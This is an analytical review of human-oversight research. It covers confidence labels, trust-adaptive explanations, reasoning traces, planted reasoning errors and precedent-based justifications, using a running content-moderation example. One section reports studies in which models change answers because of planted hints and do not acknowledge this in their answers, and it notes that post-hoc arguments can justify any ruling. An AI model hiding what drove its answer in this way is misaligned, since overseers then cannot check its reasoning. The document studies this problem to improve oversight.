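A confidence score is easy to read, but an overseer can't check it. It is useful only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied what happens when an AI's confidence doesn't follow this pattern. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

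The researchers call the AI's confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated on the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. After participants saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

Fregosi and colleagues compared puzzles on which the AI's confidence label happened to match whether its answer was correct with puzzles on which it didn't, so their result doesn't show that a well-calibrated system raises accuracy by 20 points. A well-calibrated AI that is 80% confident will be wrong one time in five, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated if the AI labelled its confidence "high". The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty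 may have contributed to the result. Because every answer came with a label, the study can't show whether people would have done better without labels.

In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, the AI's confidence labels mostly persuaded people without informing them. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label matched the AI's accuracy eight times, marking correct answers high or wrong answers low, and was misleading seven times. The researchers had not told participants how well the labels matched the AI's accuracy. Yet when participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI's was right, they usually switched if its confidence was high and usually kept their own answer if it was low.

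### Explanations that depend on trust

If explanations mostly make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, a designer could show them only to people who accept too few. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this in *Adjust for Trust* (2026) with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned whose answer had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

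People's reliance followed their trust. For example, when doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then compared three groups. One never saw explanations, another always saw a short argument for the AI's answer, and the third saw it only when their trust was below 5. In low-trust cases, the third group underrelied on the AI 13% to 31% less than the group without explanations, depending on the task, and its final accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. Always showing the argument did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate.

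In another experiment, people whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the AI might be wrong, which reduced their overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing these reasons all the time helped less.

Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write a supporting argument for every possible answer, right or wrong, so the benefit may have come mostly from moving people's criterion back towards the middle. The researchers point out that the combined total of overreliance and underreliance fell, so one did not simply replace the other. But a shift in criterion alone can lower that total, as it would for Overseer A. Hit and false-alarm rates for the low-trust cases would show whether d′ had risen.

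Some of the effect may also have come from waiting, because participants who saw a supporting argument couldn't answer for 15 seconds. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause without any argument reduced errors among people with high trust, but nobody tested the same pause on people with low trust. The comparison of low-trust cases is also not fully randomized, because the explanations people had already seen could affect whether their trust was low later.

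The approach would be hard to use in the moderator's job. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, but she rarely would. The system would also need to know how much she trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods for estimating trust from past cases, and the best one's estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.5. Even with a perfect estimate, it would matter why her trust was low. If she had noticed that the system had recently become less accurate, supporting arguments would push her to approve more when she was right to doubt it.

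## Step-by-step reasoning shown to human overseers

The reasoning steps shown with a language model's ruling, as in the second version of the moderator's job, may be the text the model generated before the ruling, a condensed version of that text, or a justification that a model wrote after the ruling was fixed. All three can look alike on the moderator's screen.

### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

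A model uses its reasoning trace as input when it generates the answer. A trace for the landlord post might include points for and against removal: the post names a private person and gives a time and place, but the place is an office where tenants normally go to complain. It might end with a decision to remove the post because the rule covers any call to confront someone. A summary of the trace might keep the argument for removal and drop the point about the office. A *post-hoc explanation* starts from the finished ruling, and a model could write an equally fluent one for leaving the post up.

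Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the model's reasoning, while DeepSeek's R1 exposes the raw trace. In one of their examples, R1's trace applies a known shortcut to an integral, raises doubt about whether the shortcut is always valid, and derives it again. GPT-4o mini's summary of the trace applies the shortcut without the doubt or the second derivation. People who read only the summary did not see this doubt, which may have been a clue to how reliable the answer was.

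### Whether the reasoning reports what drove the answer

Researchers usually test whether reasoning is faithful by introducing something that influences the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version, in which researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Another model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If the hint changed 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledged its influence in 120 of them, the score would be 60%.

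The result can depend on which text the researchers examine. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often models acknowledged a hint in their traces and in the text of their answers, and three of them showed an extreme gap:

| | Hint acknowledged in trace | Hint acknowledged in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

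An overseer who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. The paper treats the figures as a rough indication. They come from a keyword search, which may count a trace that mentions the hint without admitting that it mattered. They also don't show that traces are faithful in general. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work in which reasoning models failed to acknowledge hints even in their traces. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues as evidence that models are not always faithful to their traces.

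Even a perfect score would cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant. Suppose the moderation system tends to remove any post that many users have reported, whatever it contains. An explanation of the landlord ruling that cites only the harassment rule would leave this out, and the moderator could approve many such removals without noticing the pattern.

Fok and Weld considered faithfulness less important for a single ruling than whether the reasoning lets a person check the answer. But Palod and colleagues also cite research that found only a loose correlation between whether a trace is correct and whether its answer is correct. If that holds for moderation, a moderator who checked every step would still learn only a little about whether the ruling was right.

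### Five ways of presenting the same answers

Palod and colleagues tested how well people judge answers that they can't easily verify. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw the AI's answers to eight problems, four correct and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

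The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace in under 250 words.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another DeepSeek model argued that the answer was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, in which a model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

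Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set.

They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their own acceptance rates don't support this conclusion. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from those rates:

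| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 40.9% |

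People who saw traces accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, without accepting more wrong ones. If traces had merely persuaded them, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen too. The values of d′ and c suggest that traces gave people somewhat better evidence, which lowers acceptance of wrong answers, but also made them readier to accept any answer, which raises it. These effects roughly cancelled out for wrong answers, while both increased acceptance of correct ones.

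Two-sided explanations raised d′ by about as much as traces did, but did not change c. People judged 60.4% of the answers correctly with either one. They accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with traces (46.9% against 54.0%), but also fewer correct ones (67.7% against 75.0%). The two groups seem to have differed in how readily they accepted answers, but not in how well they told correct answers from wrong ones.

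These results are uncertain because each condition had only about 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. The 7-point difference between traces and two-sided explanations in accepting wrong answers has a standard error of about 7 points. The increase in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 is about 1.6 times its standard error, so the study doesn't establish that traces help either. The clearest effect is the rise in acceptance of correct answers with traces, at 2.2 standard errors, but even that figure is calculated as if each person's eight judgments were independent. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons in their main results.

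The false-trust figures are another problem for their reading. The researchers state in the introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that participants without an explanation lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. But people were assigned to conditions at random, so the other groups should have known no more to begin with. A simpler interpretation is that the explanations helped a little.

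All five groups would have made poor overseers. If 80 of every 100 rulings were correct and the moderator had the same hit and false-alarm rates as the group with traces, she would approve about 11 flawed rulings and reject 20 correct ones. With the rates of the group given two-sided explanations, she would approve about nine flawed rulings and reject 26 correct ones. If both mistakes counted equally, she would do better in either case by approving everything unread, which would result in only 20 mistakes.

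### How much a helpful explanation is worth

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. Participants found the traces least helpful, even though these were the only texts R1 had generated on the way to its answer.

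Palod and colleagues also report accuracy separately for explanations that people found helpful and unhelpful. From these figures, one can calculate how often the AI was right in each case:

| | AI right when explanation seemed helpful | AI right when it seemed unhelpful | Answers accepted when it seemed helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 55% | 44% | 87% |
| Summary of trace | 52% | 47% | 77% |
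| One-sided explanation | 51% | 47% | 69% |
| Two-sided explanation | 53% | 43% | 60% |

By Bayes' rule, finding a trace helpful should have raised a person's trust in the answer from 50% to about 55%, but participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful. However, they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

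One-sided explanations carried almost no information of this kind, which is unsurprising because the researchers instructed the model to explain why the answer was correct whether or not it was.

Two-sided explanations can have a similar weakness. In the example about the integral, the AI's answer is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the answer itself. A list like this could accompany any answer and would make people doubt correct and wrong ones alike.

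A useful argument against removing the post in the landlord ruling would mention that tenants normally complain at the office. A warning that the system might have misread the tone would be less useful, because it would apply to almost every post in the queue.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

A person can notice a bad step and still misjudge the answer, or judge the answer correctly without reading the steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore separately measures whether people understand how the steps fit together, whether they can find the flawed one, and whether their trust follows the evidence they see.

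Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in reasoning about moral questions to see whether people would notice them. They used 400 scenarios, each with an image, a short description and a reference label that classed the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. For each scenario, they prepared one verdict that matched the label and one that didn't. The reasoning was either clean or contained one of three errors:

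- An *omission* left out a step that the verdict depended on.
- A *contradiction* conflicted with something the reasoning had already stated.
- A *hallucination* added a detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

The researchers also varied the tone with words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely". Each of 800 online participants saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

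| | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest errors to spot, probably because there is no faulty text to point to. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common error when the researchers used GPT-5.2 to judge unaltered reasoning from six models. The landlord ruling would have this flaw, because its reasoning leaves out the fact that people take complaints to an office.

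Park and colleagues found that people's trust was strongly correlated with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). Contradictions and hallucinations in the reasoning also lowered trust by about one point. These results support their claim that people often base their trust on agreement, but they go too far in adding that this holds whatever the flaws in the reasoning.

They also found that people who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error, and they describe this as reduced scrutiny. Results for correct and incorrect verdicts suggest another explanation:

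| | Error reported, correct verdict | Error reported, incorrect verdict | d′, correct verdict | d′, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

People reported more errors when the verdict was incorrect, but they also reported many more in clean reasoning. Their ability to tell flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, measured by d′, was no lower when the verdict was correct. People who disliked a verdict seem to have been more willing to call its reasoning faulty, but no better at finding the planted error. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because reasoning that leads to a verdict most people reject arguably contains an error, even if the researchers class it as clean.

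Confident wording had a similar effect. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these three rates appear to include error reports about clean reasoning, because they average about 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. If so, a confident tone may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. Separate rates for clean and flawed reasoning would be needed to show whether people became worse at spotting errors.

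### When bad reasoning supports a correct answer

Two of the experiments support Fok and Weld's warning that bad reasoning can lead people to reject a good answer. In the study by Park and colleagues, errors planted in the reasoning lowered agreement with correct verdicts from 5.86 to between 4.62 and 5.15. Agreement with incorrect verdicts was already low, at 2.54, and changed by half a point at most. Flawed reasoning therefore narrowed the gap in agreement between correct and incorrect verdicts, mainly by making people doubt the correct ones.

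*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with factual questions. Its 68 online participants each saw six answers with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw. The reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of doubt or neither. In one flawed example, the AI places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast.

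Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The AI's answer appears to have been correct every time, so every rejection was a false alarm, and flawed reasoning raised the false-alarm rate from 6% to 14%. Expressions of doubt also lowered acceptance. Participants accepted 96% of answers presented as certain, 91% of those with no statement of confidence and 84% of those presented with doubt.

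Many participants wrote that they used the reasoning to check the AI's logic, and the drop in acceptance suggests that some of them did. But the experiment can't show whether checking would help them catch wrong answers. Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none, although no group in their study saw answers without reasoning.

The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference. Some participants saw the reasoning at once, some after a short delay and some only if they clicked a button. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

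### Solving problems with the reasoning in view

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used an AI to solve problems themselves. Each of the 559 participants answered ten LSAT-style logic questions and had to consult a chatbot at least once per question. The researchers chose questions on which both of their models scored five out of ten. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and could then click a button to reveal the answer.

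| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Brier score for confidence in own answers | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| AUC for confidence in own answers | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |

Summaries raised trust in the AI without improving scores. This is the study's clearest result, because GPT-5 produced the answers in both groups. The summary group also took longer, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43 for the other group, though some of that time went on extra questions about the reasoning.

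The result for full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 doesn't expose its traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models scored the same on the ten questions but may have differed in style and errors. People in this group also saw the reasoning before the answer, while the summary group saw the summary and answer together. Any of these differences could have contributed to the lower scores.

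People who saw full traces overestimated their scores the most, but only because they scored lower; their estimates were almost identical to those of people who saw no reasoning. Their poor Brier score has the same cause, since their confidence in their own answers was also about the same. AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that traces changed people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

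These scores measure people's trust in their own answers. People in the two groups with reasoning also rated their confidence in the model's answer from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 78 with full traces and 77 with summaries, for a model that was right half the time. If those ratings are treated as probabilities, the signed gap is 27 or 28 points. Some of the gap exists because the researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong. The answer-only group didn't give this rating, so the study can't show whether reasoning widened the gap.

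Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people enjoy reading fluent reasoning and mistake that feeling for a sign that they are doing well. People who rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting also overestimated their scores more. But the researchers collected both the ratings and the score estimates after the task, so believing they had done well may have made people enjoy the chatbot more.

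### What could explain the differences

The effects of confident wording differed between studies. Sun and colleagues found that it changed trust and acceptance, while Park and colleagues found that it changed only how often people reported errors. Sun and colleagues added a whole sentence about the AI's certainty and showed every participant all three versions, so the contrast was easy to notice. Park and colleagues changed a few words, and each participant saw only one version. People also tend to have their own opinions on moral questions, so tone may have less influence on whether they agree.

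The studies' findings on traces also seem to conflict. Traces may have helped people judge exam answers, but they were associated with lower scores on the logic questions. The different models and the order of presentation could explain this. Length could also be a factor, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers. The participants also differed in how much they could contribute. People solving the logic questions did better than the AI, so following its reasoning could lower their scores, while most people judging the exam answers had little else to rely on.

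Palod and colleagues collected some evidence on this. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows the share of the AI's answers that they judged correctly:

| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
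| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

When people couldn't solve a problem, their judgments were better with every kind of explanation. When they thought they knew the solution, they did best with the answer alone and much worse with traces or two-sided explanations. The paper recommends two-sided explanations for people who aren't confident of solving a problem, but on problems people couldn't solve, traces were associated with slightly higher accuracy and slightly less false trust.

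These comparisons are weak because the paper doesn't give the number of judgments in each group and participants rated their own knowledge. But if the pattern is real, the moderator would gain most from reasoning steps on posts she couldn't judge unaided, such as those that rely on slang she doesn't know. On posts she would have judged correctly by herself, the steps could lead her to the wrong decision.

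## Cited precedents and sources shown to human overseers

In the third version of the moderator's job, the system justifies its ruling on the landlord post by citing two earlier removals: the post with the restaurant owner's home address and the one about waiting for a teacher outside her school.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares AI systems with judges, uses an old dictionary definition of a precedent as an earlier case that people may take as an example or a rule for later ones. The two removals can serve as examples, but the rule they set is less clear. They fit a rule against sending readers to confront a private person at a known place, which the landlord post breaks, but they fit equally well a rule against sending readers to someone's home or to a school, which the post doesn't break. Caputo notes that when precedents support several rules equally,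 judges choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. The moderator would have to choose between these two rules in the same way.

### How a system builds a precedent explanation

A full precedent explanation takes four steps:

1. *Retrieve* earlier cases that resemble the new one. For example, the system might pull up the 15 past rulings closest to the landlord post.
2. *Select* the ones that apply. A post about a landlord's rude emails may use similar words but have nothing to do with sending people to confront him.
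3. *State the likeness.* Both the restaurant post and the landlord post name a private person and tell readers where to find him.
4. *Address the differences.* The restaurant post gave a home address and the landlord post points to an office, so the system should explain why that doesn't matter.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) gives a practical method for retrieval and selection. A language model converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then retrieves the past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new post's. Lawyers can search databases indexed by features such as jurisdiction, but Chen and Zhang don't expect most websites to have them. A person or a model then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. To save effort, the method doesn't ask for reasons, so it leaves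 out the last two steps.

Those two steps give the moderator most of what they need. Almost any two posts are similar in some ways and different in others, so a precedent supports the ruling only if the similarities matter more than the differences.

### When a precedent settles the next case

Sometimes the differences don't need weighing because they all favor the same decision. If the site removed one post, it should also remove any post that is at least as bad in every relevant respect. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning, from the Latin for "with stronger reason".

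Suppose a new post gives a baker's home address and urges the author's 50,000 followers to go and frighten him. The table compares this post with the restaurant post and with a version that gives the bakery's address instead.

| | Restaurant post (removed) | Baker post, home address | Baker post, bakery address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where readers should go | His home | His home | His shop |
| What they should do | Visit him | Frighten him | Frighten him |
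| Followers | 2,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Does the precedent require removal? | – | Yes | No |

The post with the baker's home address is as bad as the restaurant post in one respect and worse in the other two, so if the restaurant post had to be removed, this one does too. That inference would fail if the post gave the bakery's address instead, because sending people to a shop is milder than sending them to a home. The site might still have good reason to remove the post, but the restaurant case would no longer prove it.

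Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), set out the rule formally. Each case has a value on several dimensions, such as the place or the number of followers, and each dimension has an order that says which values favour a given outcome more. Write v(d, c) for the value of precedent c on dimension d, and v(d, f) for the value of the new case f. The precedent forces its own outcome s on the new case if:

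v(d, c) ≤ₛ v(d, f) for every dimension d

Here ≤ₛ means "favours outcome s no more than". Any dimension that fails this test is a *relevant difference*, and a single one stops the precedent from forcing the outcome.

The landlord post has such a difference because it sends readers to an office, so neither of the moderator's precedents requires its removal, however similar they look.

The rule also depends on having the right list of dimensions. If the baker post had warned the baker by quoting someone else's threat, it would look just as bad on all three dimensions in the table, but removing it would be a mistake. A moderator can spot a missing dimension like this only by thinking about the post itself.

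### Arguing past a difference

When a precedent doesn't force the outcome, the system has to argue that the differences between the precedent and the new case don't matter. Peters and colleagues model this as a debate between two players. The proponent cites a precedent with the same outcome as the ruling and as few relevant differences from the new case as possible. The opponent can point out how the new case is weaker, or cite a case that went the other way. The proponent can reply that the new case is stronger in another respect that makes up for the weakness. For the landlord post, the system might argue that the author named a day when readers could be sure of finding the landlord, and that this makes up for sending them to an office instead of a home.

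Prakken and Ratsma designed the original version of this method to justify any classifier's predictions after the fact. In that version, the proponent may claim that something compensates for a weakness without saying what. The proponent can therefore always win, so the method can justify any prediction, right or wrong. An overseer who sees only the winning argument can't tell from its existence whether the prediction is right.

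Peters and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which a strength must outweigh the weakness, based on importance scores from a trained classifier. They used the method itself to make predictions, and counted how often precedents could justify both possible outcomes. The table gives the results for the more elaborate of their two ways of ranking importance. The random forest is a standard classifier that doesn't cite precedents.

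| Prediction task | Cases where precedents justified both outcomes | Precedent method: accuracy on all cases | Precedent method: accuracy where only one outcome was justified | Random forest: accuracy on all cases | Random forest: accuracy on the same one-outcome cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admission | 12% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Customers switching provider | 16% | 77% | 82% | 79% | 82% |
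| Suicide attacks among terrorist incidents | 12% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Reoffending | 86% | 67% | 75% | 66% | 71% |

Precedents could justify either prediction about reoffending in 86% of cases, and in 97% with the simpler ranking. A parole examiner who saw a good argument for "will reoffend" would usually not know that the same database could supply one for "won't reoffend".

Predictions were more accurate when precedents supported only one outcome, partly because these cases were easier. The random forest also did better on them. But a moderator could still use whether precedents supported one outcome or both to decide where to spend her time. If the system told her it could also have justified leaving the landlord post up, she would know the ruling needed a closer look. Peters and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people, and they call for a systematic user study.

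### What an overseer can check

The moderator can check that the restaurant case exists, that the site removed the restaurant post, and that this post resembles the landlord post in the ways given in the explanation. She can do this in a minute or two if the explanation links to the original post and ruling.

These checks would catch some failures but not others:

| Failure | Example | How she could find out |
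|---|---|---|
| Fabricated precedent | The site never ruled on a post about a teacher | Look up the case |
| Misdescribed precedent | The post asked parents to wait for the teacher with flowers on her last day | Read the original post |
| Selectively chosen precedent | The site left up five similar posts about landlords | Search for similar cases with the opposite outcome |
| Wrongly decided precedent | The restaurant owner lived above his restaurant, and the post was a call to protest there | Judge the old case again |

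*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models invented sources or misrepresented real ones. A site can largely prevent fabrication by having the system copy its citations from a database of past rulings. The citations will then exist whether the new ruling is right or wrong, so confirming that they exist gives a moderator no reason to trust the ruling more, though the moderator may still find it reassuring.

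Selective citation is harder to notice because each cited case can be genuine, accurately described and correctly decided. Suppose the system retrieves 15 similar cases and cites two in which the post was removed. If the site removes 80% of posts like this one, the 15 cases will almost certainly include at least two removals. If it removes only 20%, they will still include at least two about 83% of the time, assuming the cases are independent. Two cited removals are therefore very weak evidence that the site usually removes such posts. The moderator would learn much more from the outcomes of all 15 cases.

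Unlike irrelevant precedents, wrongly decided ones are more misleading the more closely they match the new case. If the site has mistakenly removed several calls to protest outside shops, those cases may be excellent matches for the next such call. If approved rulings then join the database, each repetition of the mistake adds another precedent for it.

### How well models tell precedents apart

Even a system that doesn't cherry-pick its cases may fail to identify which differences between cases matter. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* with six language models from 2025. They generated pairs of trade-secret cases and presented each case as a list of four facts, each favouring one side. They also gave the models a diagram of how such facts support broader legal concerns.

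The models had three tasks, with 253 pairs for each:

- List every difference that weakens the comparison with the precedent.
- Take one difference and decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it, and whether a lawyer could downplay it.
- Find all the *significant* differences, which a lawyer can emphasise but not downplay.

A lawyer can downplay a difference if another fact serves the same purpose. In the moderation example, the restaurant post included a home address and the landlord post doesn't. If the address mattered because it let readers find the man, the system can downplay the difference, since the office and the day in the landlord post serve the same purpose. But if it mattered because people should be safe at home, nothing in the landlord post replaces it.

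| | Five reasoning models | One model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences | 100% | 100% |
| Judge one difference | 65–92% | 30% |
| Find all the significant differences | 11–34% | 0% |

The scoring somewhat understates how well the models did on the last task, because a model got no credit if it found most of the significant differences but missed one. But accumulated small errors can't easily explain the whole drop. GPT-5 judged single differences correctly 92% of the time. If it had kept that accuracy and its errors were independent, it would have judged every difference correctly 72% of the time in sets of four and 52% of the time in sets of eight, but no model scored above 34%.

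When judging single differences, GPT-5 generated 45% more reasoning text on average for its wrong answers than for its right ones, perhaps because the harder comparisons needed more reasoning.

Newer models may do better, and moderation rules may be simpler than trade-secret law. But the models tested received tidy lists of facts, while a moderation system has to extract them from posts first. If the same pattern holds there, a system could give the moderator a complete list of differences but explain poorly which ones matter. She would do better to use the list and judge the importance of each difference herself.

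### Deciding from precedents with Case Law Grounding

Case Law Grounding, a method Chen and Zhang introduced in 2023, is the best-known test of whether precedents improve moderation decisions. The researchers recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 online participants to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from written rules or guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases and marked which ones applied as precedents, and software then derived the decision from the marked cases. The researchers also ran both methods with a language model in place of the participants.

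Decisions counted as accurate if they matched the community's recorded moderation decisions or the group's toxicity ratings. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the precedent method was than the rules:

| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: raters who had seen toxic posts but never been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: raters who had been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
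| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but they don't show that precedents help a person oversee an AI. Participants decided cases themselves and never saw an AI's ruling, so the experiment couldn't measure a hit rate or false-alarm rate. They also saw the 15 closest cases, whichever way the community had decided them, rather than two or three chosen by a system to support a conclusion it had already reached.

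After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where the precedent method had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules, except in AmItheAsshole, where they were 20 points more accurate. The moderator makes a free decision too, so she may get little of the method's benefit even if she reads the precedents carefully.

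The evidence for this is not strong. The groups were small, so free decisions could have been moderately better than rule-based ones without the difference reaching significance. Chen and Zhang compared both the binding and the free decisions with the rule-based ones, but don't report a direct test of binding against free. Still, people seem to have been better at recognising which past cases applied than at using them to reach the community's decision. So a site could ask the moderator to mark the cases that apply, then alert her if most of them went against the system's ruling.

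The number of cases may also matter. When Chen and Zhang simulated smaller sets, accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one group and five for another, but was still rising at ten for Games. Accuracy was erratic with only one or three cases, although differences between neighbouring set sizes were not significant.

### Explaining predictions with similar cases

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson studied how people respond when an AI explains its prediction with a past case. Their system used 85 real cases to predict whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on facts such as how much the person had drunk and for how long. Each of the 89 participants saw 12 predictions, and the researchers didn't tell them that about half were wrong.

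The explanations came in four designs:

- The most similar past case.
- The same case with a table of similarities and differences.
- The same case with the similarities and differences in sentences.
- The same case with a *counterexample*, the most similar case with the opposite outcome.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how good and how convincing each explanation was, and whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions. The counterexample design got the lowest ratings, with trust about 0.3 points lower than with the table. When the researchers controlled for whether the prediction was wrong and how similar the cited case was, the counterexample design scored significantly lower than the other three designs on every rating.

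Gates and colleagues expected counterexamples to improve the explanations but describe their effect as detrimental. However, half the predictions were wrong, so some loss of trust was appropriate. The published comparisons of the four designs don't show whether counterexamples lowered trust more in wrong predictions than in right ones. Participants didn't accept or reject the predictions, so the study has no hit or false-alarm rates.

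Some evidence suggests that participants noticed problems. The correctness of the prediction significantly affected all three ratings, and the similarity of the cited case affected how convincing they found the explanation and how much they trusted the system. The researchers think wrong predictions and poor matches lowered the ratings, but say they can't be certain of the direction. If they are right, an overseer can use a visibly poor match as a warning.

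Gates and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cunningham and colleagues in which people found predictions about alcohol limits much more convincing with a similar case than with a rule. This shows that cases are persuasive, but not that they are informative. In another early experiment, by Doyle and colleagues, counterexamples made little difference overall but were useful when people thought the system's recommendation was wrong. The study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues is more direct evidence that similar cases can help people recognise an AI's errors.

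These results probably carry over best to simple moderation decisions with a few clear features, such as whether a post contains a phone number. Participants already knew that drinking more raises blood alcohol, so they could easily see which differences mattered and in which direction. The moderator judging the landlord post has to work this out. Gates and colleagues suggest that counterexamples might be more valuable in fields that need more expertise, where people could use them to see where the boundary between decisions lies.

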